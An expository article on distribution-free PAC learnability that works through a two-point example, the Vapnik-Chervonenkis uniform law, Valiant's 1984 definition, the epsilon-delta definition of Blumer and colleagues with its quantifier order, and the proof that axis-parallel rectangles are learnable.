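# Distribution-free PAC learnability: the definition, its product-measure form, and the roles of epsilon and delta

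## Concepts, samples, measures and error

A class of concepts is distribution-free PAC learnable if a single learning rule, given enough random labelled examples, will probably return an approximately correct hypothesis, whichever concept in the class labels the examples and whatever probability distribution produces them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The notion belongs to learning theory, the study of when a finite number of examples can support a general rule.

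*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) illustrates the problem with the concept of "medium build" in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between five feet four and six feet. A learner who does not know these limits looks at the records of some randomly chosen men, each marked as of medium build or not, and tries to find a rule that will classify the next man correctly. The learner may know in advance that the answer is a rectangle on a chart of height against weight, but does not know which rectangle it is or how heights and weights vary in the population.

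In the same paper, Blumer and colleagues built a much smaller case for a proof, with only two possible instances. It can be worked out by hand, and all the terms of the theory apply to it.

### Domain, concepts and target

The domain X is the set of all possible instances, for example all pairs of a height and a weight. A concept is a subset of X, and its members are the positive instances. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines a concept as a function from X to {0, 1} and notes that the two definitions are equivalent, since the function is 1 inside the subset and 0 outside it. If X = {a, b}, for example, the concept {a} is the function with value 1 at a and 0 at b.

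Every concept must be a measurable subset of X. The measurable subsets are the ones that have a probability, and they form a family that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any sequence of them. We can count every subset of a finite domain as measurable, but we generally cannot do this on the real line, and there is a separate literature on the problems this causes for learning.

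A concept class C is a set of concepts that the learner knows in advance. Knowing the class can greatly reduce the number of concepts the learner must consider. Servedio's standard example is the class of conjunctions, concepts of the form "red, and made of metal, and not round". With k yes-or-no attributes there are 3^k conjunctions, because each attribute can appear unnegated, appear negated, or be omitted. Ten attributes give 59,049 conjunctions, whereas the domain of 1,024 points has 2^1024 subsets.

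In the two-point example, C = {{a}, {a, b}}. The domain has four subsets, and a learner who knows C can rule out the empty set and {b}. The target concept c is the member of C that labels the examples, and the learner does not know which member it is. Since a is positive in either case, the learner is uncertain only about the label of b.

This class is small, but it has the feature that makes learning difficult. Its two concepts agree at a, so an example of a gives no information about the target. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls a class "distinct" if two of its concepts agree at one point and disagree at another. In the class {{a}, {b}}, by contrast, the concepts disagree everywhere, so one example of either point identifies the target. Blumer and colleagues call such a class trivial, along with any class that has a single member.

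### The probability measure and the sample

Examples arrive at random. A probability measure μ assigns each measurable subset of X a number between 0 and 1. The whole domain has measure 1, and the measure of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures, even for an infinite sequence of sets. In the example μ(a) = 0.9 and μ(b) = 0.1. (Strictly these are the measures of the sets {a} and {b}.)

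The learner does not know μ either, and in the distribution-free theory μ may be any probability measure on X. Servedio argues that a theory should assume as little as possible about the conditions in which a learner will have to perform, because little may be known about them.

A sample of size n is a sequence (x₁, …, xₙ) of points drawn independently from X according to μ. The same example can occur twice, and a rule may take account of the order, so what is often called a "training set" is really a sequence, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning*. The samples of size n are therefore the points of X^n, the set of all sequences of n points of X.

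Independence means that probabilities multiply. The product measure μ^n is the probability measure on X^n that respects this. For any measurable sets A₁, …, Aₙ, the probability that x₁ lies in A₁, x₂ in A₂ and so on is μ(A₁) × … × μ(Aₙ), and this requirement fixes the probability of every other measurable set of samples too. For n = 2 the example has four samples:

| Sample | Product | μ² |
|---|---|---|
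| (a, a) | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| (a, b) | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| (b, a) | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| (b, b) | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |

The four probabilities add up to 1. The probability that b occurs at least once in the sample is the sum of the last three, 0.19. The target doesn't affect these probabilities, since μ^n depends only on μ and n.

Suppose the draws were not independent, and every draw after the first repeated it. Each draw alone would still produce a with probability 0.9, but (a, a) would have probability 0.9, (b, b) would have probability 0.1, and mixed samples could not occur. A sample of a million points would be no more likely to contain b than a sample of one.

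### Learning rules and consistency

In a labelled sample, each point is paired with its label, which is 1 if the point belongs to the target and 0 if it does not. With target {a, b}, the sample (a, b) becomes ((a, 1), (b, 1)), and with target {a}, it becomes ((a, 1), (b, 0)). The sample (a, a) becomes ((a, 1), (a, 1)) under both targets.

A learning rule L is a function that maps each finite labelled sample to a hypothesis, which is a measurable subset of X. The same labelled sample therefore always gives the same hypothesis. In the running example, the rule returns {a, b} if the sample contains b with label 1, and {a} otherwise.

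None of this requires that the rule can be carried out in practice. Blumer and colleagues defer all questions of computability when they define learning, whereas Servedio, whose subject is efficient algorithms, includes a limit on running time in the definition. Authors also differ on which hypotheses a rule may return. A rule is called proper if it returns only members of C. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, and Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, consider only proper rules, while Blumer and colleagues allow a separate space of hypotheses because it sometimes makes the computation easier. The two-point rule is proper, so it counts as a learning rule under either convention.

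A rule is consistent if its hypothesis agrees with every label in the sample, whichever concept in C supplied the labels. The two-point rule is consistent because both of its possible hypotheses contain a, and it copies the label of b whenever b is in the sample. Every class has a consistent rule. Blumer and colleagues obtain one by arranging the concepts in an order in which every non-empty collection has a first member, and returning the first concept that fits the sample. If {a} comes before {a, b}, this method gives the two-point rule. The opposite order gives another consistent rule, which returns {a, b} unless b appears in the sample with the label 0.

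A hypothesis can be consistent with the sample and still have a large error, because consistency concerns only the points in the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a memorising rule whose hypothesis contains exactly the sample points labelled 1. They apply it to points drawn uniformly from a square of area 2, where the target is a smaller square of area 1 inside it. The hypothesis is always consistent with the sample. But however large the sample is, the hypothesis contains only finitely many points, so it misclassifies the rest of the inner square and has error 1/2.

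### Error, and how often it occurs

The symmetric difference h Δ c is the set of points that belong to exactly one of the hypothesis h and the target c. The error of h is μ(h Δ c), the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh draw from μ. If the target is {a, b}, the hypothesis {a} differs from it only at b, so its error is μ(b) = 0.1. The hypothesis {b} has error 0.9, the empty set has error 1, and {a, b} has error 0.

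Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*, treats this quantity as a distance between two concepts. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but two different sets can be at distance zero. If μ(b) were 0, then {a} and {a, b} would be at distance zero, and a learner would never see b, the only point where they differ. Diochnos observes that a hypothesis with zero error under every measure must equal the target, because if the two disagreed at some point, a measure with all its weight on that point would give the hypothesis an error of 1.

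Now the pieces fit together. If the target is {a}, the rule never errs. If the target is {a, b}, the rule returns {a}, with error 0.1, on exactly the samples that contain only a, and on all others it returns {a, b}, with error 0. So it remains to find how probable an all-a sample is, and the product measure gives 0.9^n:

| Sample size n | Chance of an all-a sample | Error of the hypothesis in that case |
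|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| 10 | about 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 29 | about 0.047 | 0.1 |

Twenty-nine is the smallest size at which the chance drops below one in twenty.

The two columns of probabilities measure different things, and conflating them is a common source of confusion about PAC learning. The 0.1 is the error of the hypothesis, which is the μ-measure of the set of points {b}. The 0.9^n is the probability that the rule produces a hypothesis with that error, which is the μ^n-measure of the set containing only the sample (a, …, a). Campos and colleagues write the error as a function of the sample and define the "bad-sample event" as the set of samples on which this function exceeds a chosen level. At a level of 0.05, the bad-sample event in the example contains only the all-a sample. When learning theorists say that something holds "with confidence 95 per cent", the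 95 per cent is the measure of a set of samples, as Duan (2011) explains in *Bounding the Fat Shattering Dimension of a Composition Function Class*.

More examples make the bad sample less likely but do not reduce the error when it occurs. After a thousand draws of a in a row, {a} still has error 0.1. With 29 examples, the bad sample has probability about 0.047 and leads to a hypothesis with error 0.1, while every other sample leads to a perfect hypothesis. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average error of about 0.0047, but a rule that is often slightly wrong could have the same average as one that is rarely wrong but by a lot. The PAC definition therefore sets separate tolerances, epsilon for the error and delta for the probability of a bad sample.

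Both probabilities depend on μ, and as one rises the other falls. Let β = μ(b). If the sample misses b, the error is β, and the chance of missing b is (1 − β)^n. With 29 examples and β = 0.01, the rule misses b about three times in four, but its error is then only one in a hundred. With β = 0.5, the error would be one half, but the chance of missing b is about two in a billion. This tradeoff holds even though the learner doesn't know β, which is why one guarantee can cover every measure here.

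### The two standing assumptions

The theory assumes realizability, meaning that the target lies in C. It also assumes that the sample points and test points come independently from the same μ.

Suppose the labels in the example came from {b}, which is outside C, so that realizability fails. Then a has the label 0. The hypothesis {a} is wrong everywhere, and {a, b} is wrong at a, with error 0.9. A proper rule can do no better than 0.9 with any number of examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, contrast the realizable setting with the agnostic one, in which points and labels may have any joint distribution and the learner has only to come close to the best concept in C. By that standard {a, b} would count as a success despite its error of 0.9. Their results concern an intermediate case, where a fixed function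 determines the labels but need not belong to C.

Servedio defends realizability partly on the ground that there must be some regularity to find, since no predictor of future labels could be useful if every label were an independent toss of a fair coin. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that some regularity exists. The learner still has to decide, before seeing any data, whether a particular C contains that regularity.

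The definition uses the same measure μ for the sample and the test. Servedio compares a change of measure to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. In the two-point example, suppose the sample comes from a measure with μ(b) = 0.1, but the test comes from one under which b has probability 0.9. An all-a sample of size 10 still has probability about 0.35, but the hypothesis {a} is now wrong with probability 0.9, because it misclassifies b. Diochnos describes the assumption of an unchanged distribution as typical in machine learning and usually crucial to proving rigorous results of this kind.

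## 1971 to 1984: uniform convergence and Valiant's single parameter

The definition of distribution-free learnability comes from two papers in different fields. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved a law of large numbers that holds for a whole class of events at once. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) defined what it means for an algorithm to learn a concept from random examples in a feasible amount of time. Valiant cites nine works, none by Vapnik or Chervonenkis.

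### Pattern recognition in Moscow

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together in 1962 at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. They studied pattern recognition, the task of teaching a machine to sort objects into classes from labelled examples. According to *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015), their first version of the problem did not involve probability. A teacher uses one of N known rules to label a sequence of objects, and the machine eliminates every rule that disagrees with a label. Vapnik and Chervonenkis hoped that some sequence of about log N objects would leave only the teacher's rule.

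That hope was wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,001 rules. Each of the first 1,000 rules puts a different object in class I and the rest in class II, and the last rule puts everything in class II. If the teacher uses the last rule, each object eliminates only one other rule, so the machine has to see all 1,000 to identify the teacher's rule.

In March 1963 Vapnik and Chervonenkis changed the problem. The objects now came independently from an unknown distribution, and the machine only had to find a rule with a small error under that distribution. A rule with error above ε agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so with N rules, the probability that any such rule agrees with all n examples is at most N(1 − ε)^n. This is no more than δ if n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. With 1,001 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, 199 examples are enough. They wrote the two tolerances as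 κ and η, and already treated them as separate parameters.

*Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) recounts an objection to the N in this bound. Bernoulli's theorem guarantees that the observed frequency of one fixed event approaches its probability. In 1965 Yakov Khurgin, a professor in Moscow, argued that since this is true of any decision rule, it must be true of the rule the machine chooses. Chervonenkis replied that looking for the best rule is like visiting a clinic that treats a disease, which does not show how common the disease is in Moscow.

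Chervonenkis was right, and the memorising rule from the previous section shows why. Under the uniform distribution on a square, every finite set of points has probability 0. If we fix such a set in advance, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, as Bernoulli's theorem leads us to expect. But the points of any sample themselves form a finite set, with an observed frequency of 1 and a probability of 0. Bernoulli's theorem applies to each set separately, so it does not cover a set chosen after seeing the sample.

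Khurgin objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were demanding uniform convergence, and Chervonenkis agreed that they were. The two still lacked a proof for infinite sets of rules, such as all the ways of dividing a plane with a straight line, until they found one in the summer of 1966.

### The uniform law

Let C be a class of events, that is, of measurable subsets of X. For a sample of n points, let ν(A) be the fraction of the points that fall in A. The quantity that matters is the largest gap between ν(A) and μ(A) over all A in C, and the law bounds the probability that this gap exceeds ε:

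μ^n( sup |ν(A) − μ(A)| > ε ) ≤ 4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8), for n ≥ 2/ε².

Here m is the growth function of the class C: m(r) is the largest number of different subsets that members of C can pick out from r points. If C consists of all rays x ≤ a on the real line, m(r) = r + 1, because a ray can only pick out the leftmost k points, for some k from 0 to r. If C consists of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, it can pick out every subset of any r points in the interval, so m(r) = 2^r.

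Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either m(r) = 2^r for every r, or m(r) is at most r^k + 1, where k is the first r at which m(r) is less than 2^r. Theorists now call the largest r with m(r) = 2^r the VC dimension. In the polynomial case, the bound goes to zero as n grows, because e^(−ε²n/8) shrinks faster than m(2n) grows. If m(r) = 2^r for every r, the bound is useless, since 2^(2n) grows much faster than e^(−ε²n/8) shrinks.

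For the rays, the points could be the weights of randomly chosen men. With 12,000 men and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.03. So with probability at least 0.97, the observed fraction of men weighing at most a is within 0.1 of the true fraction for all weights a at once, however weights are distributed. For a single weight fixed in advance, Chebyshev's inequality gives the same guarantee with 834 men.

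The proof shows why μ does not appear on the right-hand side. We draw 2n points and split them into two halves. If the frequency of some event in the first half is more than ε away from its probability, then with probability at least 1/2 its frequency in the second half is within ε/2 of that probability, so the two frequencies differ by at least ε/2. The probability of a gap larger than ε in the first half is therefore at most twice the probability that the two halves differ by at least ε/2 on some event.

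With the 2n points fixed, every way of dividing them into halves is equally likely, because the draws are independent. Even an infinite class picks out at most m(2n) different subsets of these points. For any one subset, the probability that its frequencies in the two halves differ by at least ε/2 is at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). Multiplying by m(2n), and by the 2 from the first step, gives the bound. The measure affects which 2n points are drawn, but the estimate for fixed points holds whichever points they are.

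Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that polynomial growth is sufficient for uniform convergence under every distribution, at a rate that depends only on the class. They also gave a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under a particular distribution μ. Let H(n) be the expected base-2 logarithm of the number of subsets that C picks out from a random sample of size n. Uniform convergence holds under μ exactly when H(n)/n tends to zero.

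This condition can hold under one measure and fail under another. With the open sets and the uniform distribution, the sample points are almost surely distinct, so H(n) = n and uniform convergence fails. If μ puts all its weight on a single point, every sample is that point repeated, so H(n) = 1 and convergence is trivial. A learner who doesn't know μ cannot check the condition. Gammerman and Vovk note that a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for one rate to cover all measures, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis understood this in 1966.

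In pattern recognition, the events are the sets h Δ c on which a rule h and the teacher's rule c disagree. Under the uniform law, every rule's observed error rate is then close to its true error rate, including that of the rule the machine chooses. The full argument from here to learnability belongs with the 1989 theorem of Blumer and colleagues. The 1971 paper refers only to "many applications", but the three-page 1968 note that announced the results mentions learning explicitly. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) quotes the note's introduction, which states that a uniform law "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

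The journal sent the note to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who passed it to Boris Gnedenko. Gnedenko told the two young men that their work was not statistics. The director of their institute eventually presented the note, and the journal moved it from probability theory to cybernetics.

### Valiant's definition

Leslie Valiant came to the subject from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. He told Kearns (2017), in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant*, that he started by asking why statistics wasn't enough to explain cognition. He had read John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap on probability and found nothing about when a learner has enough data or computation.

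In the 1984 paper, a concept is a Boolean function of t variables, each representing a proposition. An example may leave some variables undetermined, and it is positive only if the function is true for every way of filling them in. An object known to be red and metal is a positive example of "red and metal" even if nobody has recorded its shape. Valiant wanted the resources needed for learning to depend on the variables specified in natural examples, not on the possibly enormous number available.

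The learner has two sources of information. The routine EXAMPLES returns a positive example, drawn from a distribution D over the positive examples only. D can be any distribution, and Valiant describes it as how often each positive example occurs in nature. The routine ORACLE takes an example the learner constructs and returns whether it is positive. In practice the oracle might be a human expert or a database.

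Valiant chose these routines to give the teacher neither too much power nor too little. A teacher who could choose the sequence of examples could encode the whole program in it, using two examples as binary digits. With ORACLE alone, a learner might have no better method than exhaustive search. If the function is true for only one setting of 30 variables, there are about a billion settings to try.

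The definition then runs as follows, where h is an adjustable number greater than 1 (and not, as elsewhere, a hypothesis). A class of programs is learnable under a given protocol if some algorithm meets two conditions:

- Its running time is at most a polynomial in h, t and the size of the target program.
- For every program f in the class and every distribution D over the examples on which f outputs 1, it produces, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a program g in the class such that g never outputs 1 where f does not, and the examples on which f outputs 1 and g does not have total probability at most 1/h.

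The single parameter h therefore sets both the confidence and the accuracy. With h = 100, the algorithm must succeed with probability at least 99 per cent, and success means missing at most 1 per cent of the positive examples. Someone who wants 99.9 per cent confidence but would accept missing one positive example in ten has to set h = 1,000, which also requires missing at most one in a thousand. Valiant explains that a single parameter simplifies the statement of the results, and that it would be more precise to work with two independent parameters, h₁ and h₂.

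The error in this definition is one-sided, since g may be too small but never too large. In the two-point class {{a}, {a, b}}, the rule that returns {a} until it sees b meets this requirement. The rule that returns {a, b} until it sees b with the label 0 does not. EXAMPLES supplies no negative examples, so this rule returns {a, b} even when the target is {a}.

Valiant accepted that other classes might need two-sided error, and proposed a second distribution, over the negative examples, with its own bound of 1/h. His definition is stricter in one respect than the modern one, which uses a single μ over the whole domain. If positive examples have total probability 0.01 under μ, the empty hypothesis has error 0.01 and may count as approximately correct, but it fails under Valiant's definition because it misses every positive example.

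### The urn

The paper's probabilistic argument depends on one lemma, which Valiant illustrates with an urn containing a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. We want to draw enough marbles that, with 99 per cent confidence, the types we have drawn account for all but 1 per cent of the marbles in the urn.

Let L(h, S) be the smallest number of independent trials such that, if each succeeds with probability at least 1/h, the probability of fewer than S successes is below 1/h. Then L(100, S) draws are enough. To see why, call a draw a success if it produces a type not seen before, and suppose the unseen types still make up at least 1 per cent of the urn after all the draws. The unseen share never grows, so every draw had at least a 1 per cent chance of success. Some type is still missing, so there were fewer than S successes. By the definition of L, this happens with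 probability below 1 per cent.

Valiant proved that L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h). For h = 100 and S = 10, this bound is 200 × (10 + 4.605), or about 2,921 draws. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation with the binomial distribution puts L(100, 10) at just under 1,900.

The proportions do not matter because the argument uses only the total share of the unseen types. Suppose one type makes up 99.1 per cent of the urn and the other nine have 0.1 per cent each. We may well miss some of the nine, but missing all of them would leave only 0.9 per cent of the urn uncovered. A type common enough for its absence to matter is also likely to be drawn. The same tradeoff held in the two-point example, where the chance of missing b fell as the error from missing it rose.

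In the learning algorithms, a success is an example that forces a correction. To learn a conjunction over ten attributes, the algorithm starts with a hypothesis that requires all ten attributes and all ten of their negations, which nothing satisfies. Each time EXAMPLES returns a positive example, the algorithm deletes every requirement that the example does not meet. It never deletes a true requirement, so the hypothesis never accepts a negative example. At most 20 requirements can be deleted, so 2h(20 + ln h) examples are enough, which is about 4,921 for h = 100.

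For fixed k, the same method works for any conjunction of clauses that are each an "or" of at most k literals (variables or their negations). Valiant also proved two other classes learnable with the help of oracles: "or"s of conjunctions without negations, and expressions in which each variable occurs once. Learning the second class requires no random examples, but it uses oracles more powerful than ORACLE, and Valiant did not claim they were reasonable.

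### Limited computation and infinite classes

The 1971 paper does not model a learner, so it sets no limit on what a learner can compute. Such limits matter even when data are plentiful. The number N of Boolean circuits of a given size is finite, and ln N grows only polynomially with the size, so by the 1963 bound a modest sample is enough to rule out all the bad circuits. But finding a circuit that fits the sample may still be computationally hard. Valiant cites a result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, if factoring integers is intractable, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class of all circuits, even with both EXAMPLES and an ORACLE restricted to fully specified inputs. Servedio says Valiant's model was novel in treating statistical and computational limits together.

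Valiant went further in an interview with Communications of the ACM, saying that without the computational aspect essentially everything would count as learnable. This is true for Boolean functions of a fixed number of variables, since any such class is finite, but on infinite domains there are classes that no rule can learn at any sample size, even with unlimited computation.

Valiant's paper could not show this, because it dealt only with Boolean formulas. The urn argument needs a finite number S of possible corrections, and no such number exists for rectangles on a chart of height against weight. The uniform law still applies to these rectangles because their growth function is polynomial. Blumer and colleagues extended Valiant's model to Euclidean space by building on the methods of Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

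## 1986 to 1989: the definition with epsilon, delta and a sample-size threshold

Blumer and colleagues presented their extension of Valiant's model at a conference in Berkeley in 1986 and published the full version in 1989. They replaced Valiant's single parameter with two, ε for accuracy and δ for confidence, and defined learnability without any limit on running time. Textbooks still give essentially this definition, but treat the sample size slightly differently.

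### The definition

A concept class C is distribution-free PAC learnable if there are a learning rule L and a function s(ε, δ), whose values are whole numbers, such that for all ε and δ in (0, 1), all n ≥ s(ε, δ), all c in C and all probability measures μ on X,

μ^n( error of L's hypothesis > ε ) ≤ δ.

Here the sample consists of n independent draws from μ, labelled by c, and the error is μ(h Δ c) for the hypothesis h that L returns. Pestov and Sutherland's lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (2025) give the definition in this form, apart from small differences in which inequalities are strict. These differences do not affect which classes are learnable, because a rule that meets the definition at ε/2 and δ/2 also meets the strict version at ε and δ.

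The inequality makes sense only if the set of bad samples has a probability. If it doesn't, Blumer and colleagues require that some measurable set contain all the bad samples and have probability at most δ.

The two-point class {{a}, {a, b}} meets the definition. Its rule returns {a} until it sees b with the label 1, so it can fail at level ε only if the target is {a, b}, β = μ(b) is greater than ε, and the sample misses b. The probability of missing b is (1 − β)^n, which is less than (1 − ε)^n, so s(ε, δ) can be the smallest n for which (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. This is 59 for ε = δ = 0.05. The 29 examples in the earlier calculation were enough for β = 0.1, but 59 are enough for every β. With 58, the failure probability would be about 0.051 for β just above 0.05.

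### What each clause rules out

We can read the definition as a game. The learner, knowing only C, first chooses L and s. An opponent then chooses ε, δ, n, c and μ, in that order, and wins if the bad samples have probability greater than δ. The class is learnable if the learner can choose L and s so that no opponent can win.

The learning rule is fixed before the target and the distribution are chosen, so the threshold can depend only on C, ε and δ and cannot grow with the complexity of the target. Blumer and colleagues give the example of convex polygons in the plane. Efficient algorithms can learn a polygon from a number of examples that depends on how many edges it has, but no single number of examples is enough for all polygons, so the class is not learnable in this sense. The rule also receives only the sample, not ε or δ, so the same rule has to work for every level of accuracy and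 confidence.

A rule whose error levels off above 0 fails the definition, because the opponent can choose a smaller ε. For example, a rule whose error never falls below 0.1 loses at ε = 0.05 however many examples it has. The definition excludes ε = 0 and δ = 0 because otherwise even the two-point class would not be learnable. At ε = 0, the opponent could make β so small that the sample would almost certainly miss b. At δ = 0, the opponent could take ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, and the sample that contains only a would still have a positive probability at every n.

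The clause "all n ≥ s(ε, δ)" requires a rule to keep succeeding as the sample grows. If it succeeds with 100 examples but fails with 101, then 100 is not a threshold.

The condition "all c in C" excludes a rule that does well only on some targets, or only on average over them. In the two-point class, the rule that always returns {a} has zero error when the target is {a}. It still fails the definition, because the target could be the other concept and β could be large.

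The opponent chooses μ after n is fixed, so μ can depend on n. Suppose the domain is the whole numbers, C contains all finite sets of them, and the learner uses the memorising rule, whose hypothesis contains exactly the positive examples in the sample. For any one μ, the error tends to zero as the sample grows, because finitely many numbers carry almost all of the probability. But for any n, the opponent can choose a target with 10n members and let μ be uniform on them. The sample contains at most n of these numbers, so the error is at least 0.9. No threshold s therefore works for every μ, and the definition would be weaker if s could depend on μ. Sutherland stresses that for unlearnable classes in general, the hard distribution depends on the sample size and the algorithm, and there need not be a single distribution on which the algorithm fails however large the sample.

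Kearns argues in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* that it is reasonable to require a rule to beat an opponent with this much freedom, because the sample and the test come from the same distribution. Points that are unlikely to appear in the sample, such as b in the two-point class when β is small, therefore contribute little to the error.

The definition requires the same learning rule to work for all μ, but a hypothesis learned under one distribution need not work under another. An animal that moves from the savannah to the rain forest can use the same rule there, but it needs new examples.

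### The order of the quantifiers

PAC learnability requires a single algorithm L that works for every target c, so the learner must announce L before the opponent chooses c. If the learner could wait until c was chosen, it could announce the rule that ignores the sample and always returns c. That rule has error 0 for every μ and every n, so every class would be learnable, even the class of all measurable subsets of the plane.

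Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, has the faulty order. Its definition puts "there is an algorithm" after every distribution, every target and every ε and δ, so the algorithm can depend on the target. Read literally, this makes every class PAC learnable, and the theorem that follows, that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, would be false. For example, the open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 have infinite VC dimension, but the rule that returns the target would learn them. Zhao must intend the usual definition, because the argument given for the theorem is that no algorithm can reliably guess the labels of unseen points, whereas an algorithm chosen for a known target would not have to guess.

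Knowing μ in advance helps the learner less than knowing c. Pestov calls it learning under a single distribution when the learner announces L knowing μ but not c. This is very easy for some measures, such as one that puts all its weight on a single point. One example is then enough to learn any class, because every concept in C that labels that point correctly has error 0.

### A fixed sample size or a threshold

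Blumer and colleagues required the guarantee to hold for all targets and all distributions at a sample size of exactly m(ε, δ), rather than at every size from a threshold upward. They called a class with a rule that meets this requirement "uniformly learnable".

A rule can satisfy this definition without having a threshold above which every sample size works. For example, a rule for the two-point class could behave as before on an even number of examples and return the empty set on an odd number. Let m(ε, δ) be the smallest even number that is at least ln(1/δ)/ε. With m = m(ε, δ) examples, the failure probability is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm) ≤ δ, so the rule is a learning function in the 1989 sense. But at every odd sample size the hypothesis misses a, so its error is at least 0.9 if μ(a) = 0.9.

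The two conventions therefore disagree about some rules, but they agree about which classes are learnable. If a rule has a threshold s, it satisfies the fixed-size definition with m = s. Conversely, suppose a rule A satisfies the fixed-size definition with the function m. We build a new rule L from A.

Given n examples, L finds the largest whole number k from 2 to n for which m(1/k, 1/k) ≤ n. It applies A to the first m(1/k, 1/k) examples and ignores the rest. If there is no such k, it returns some fixed hypothesis. (The limit k ≤ n is there because m might stay small for every k. In the class {{a}, {b}}, one example always identifies the target, so without the limit there would be no largest k.)

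To see that L has a threshold, take any ε and δ, and choose a whole number K ≥ 2 with 1/K ≤ min(ε, δ). Let s(ε, δ) be the larger of K and m(1/K, 1/K). If n ≥ s(ε, δ), then L considers K, so the k it finds is at least K. Because k depends only on n, the examples that L keeps are still independent draws from μ. By the guarantee for A, the error exceeds 1/k with probability at most 1/k. Since 1/k ≤ 1/K ≤ min(ε, δ), the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The argument holds for every c and μ, and s depends on neither.

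For example, with the odd-and-even rule and n = 101, k = 29 requires 98 examples and k = 30 requires 104. L uses the first 98 examples and ignores the other three, so it never applies the rule to an odd number of examples.

The threshold in this proof can be much larger than necessary. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the odd-and-even rule needs 70 examples, but the proof gives a threshold of 6,908 because it sets K = 1,000 to satisfy the stricter of the two tolerances. The proof shows that the same classes are learnable under both conventions, but not that they need the same number of examples.

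The same construction covers two other variations. Kearns lets the algorithm take ε and δ as inputs, so that it can aim at a particular accuracy and confidence. We can turn such an algorithm into a single rule by giving it 1/k for both. Natarajan's *On Learning Sets and Functions* (1989) uses a single parameter h, as Valiant did. The proof uses m only where its two arguments are equal, so, ignoring running time, definitions with one parameter and with two give the same learnable classes.

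### Learning a rectangle

Blumer and colleagues used the definition to solve their problem about men of medium build. C contains all rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, and the target is an unknown rectangle c = [l, r] × [b, t]. Their learning rule returns the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive examples, or the empty set if there are none. To apply it, a learner only needs to track the lowest and highest weight and height among the men marked as of medium build.

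The hypothesis h always lies inside c, because c is itself a rectangle that contains all the positive examples. So h can be too small but never too large, and its error is the measure of the part of c that it leaves out. If μ(c) ≤ ε, the error cannot exceed ε whatever the sample is. If μ(c) > ε, the proof has four steps:

1. Slide a vertical line to the right from the left side of c, and stop as soon as the strip between the side and the line, with both edges included, has measure at least ε/4. This is the left strip. Construct a right, a bottom and a top strip in the same way.
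2. Suppose that some sample point falls in the left strip. This point is a positive example, so h extends at least as far left as the point does. Whatever h leaves out on the left therefore lies strictly to the left of the line. That region has measure at most ε/4, because the strip had not reached ε/4 at any earlier position of the line.
3. If each of the four strips contains a sample point, h leaves out at most ε/4 on each side, and its error is at most ε.
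4. A single draw misses a given strip with probability at most 1 − ε/4, so n independent draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n. The probability that the sample misses at least one of the four strips is then at most 4(1 − ε/4)^n, which is at most 4e^(−εn/4).

The last quantity is at most δ when n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 40 × ln 80, or about 175.3, so 176 examples are enough. The slightly sharper expression 4(1 − ε/4)^n falls below 0.05 at n = 174, so the exponential form requires only two more examples.

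The measure μ drops out in the fourth step. The position of the strips depends on both c and μ. If many of the men in c weigh almost exactly 150 pounds, for example, the left strip will be very thin. But each strip has measure at least ε/4 whatever μ is, and the bound on the probability of missing it uses nothing else about μ. The learner doesn't need to know where the strips are, because only the proof uses them. Height and weight can depend on each other in any way, since the proof only needs the men to be drawn independently of one another.

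The argument extends to boxes in d dimensions, which have 2d sides, and the bound becomes (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ). With ten measurements of each man instead of two, and the same ε and δ, 1,199 examples are enough. The argument does not extend in any obvious way to circles, half-planes or tilted rectangles, for which Blumer and colleagues used the VC dimension.

Some textbook versions of this proof work only for certain measures. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, wrote out the one-dimensional case for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In this case the concepts are the sets of numbers up to some limit, and the proof needs one strip instead of four. They found that the textbooks by Kearns and Vazirani and by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David choose each strip to have exactly the required measure, but such a strip may not exist. For example,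 suppose μ puts probability 1/2 on 0 and 1/2 on 1, the target contains all numbers up to 0.5, and ε = 0.25. An interval that ends at 0.5 has measure 1/2 if it includes 0 and measure 0 otherwise, so none has measure 0.25.

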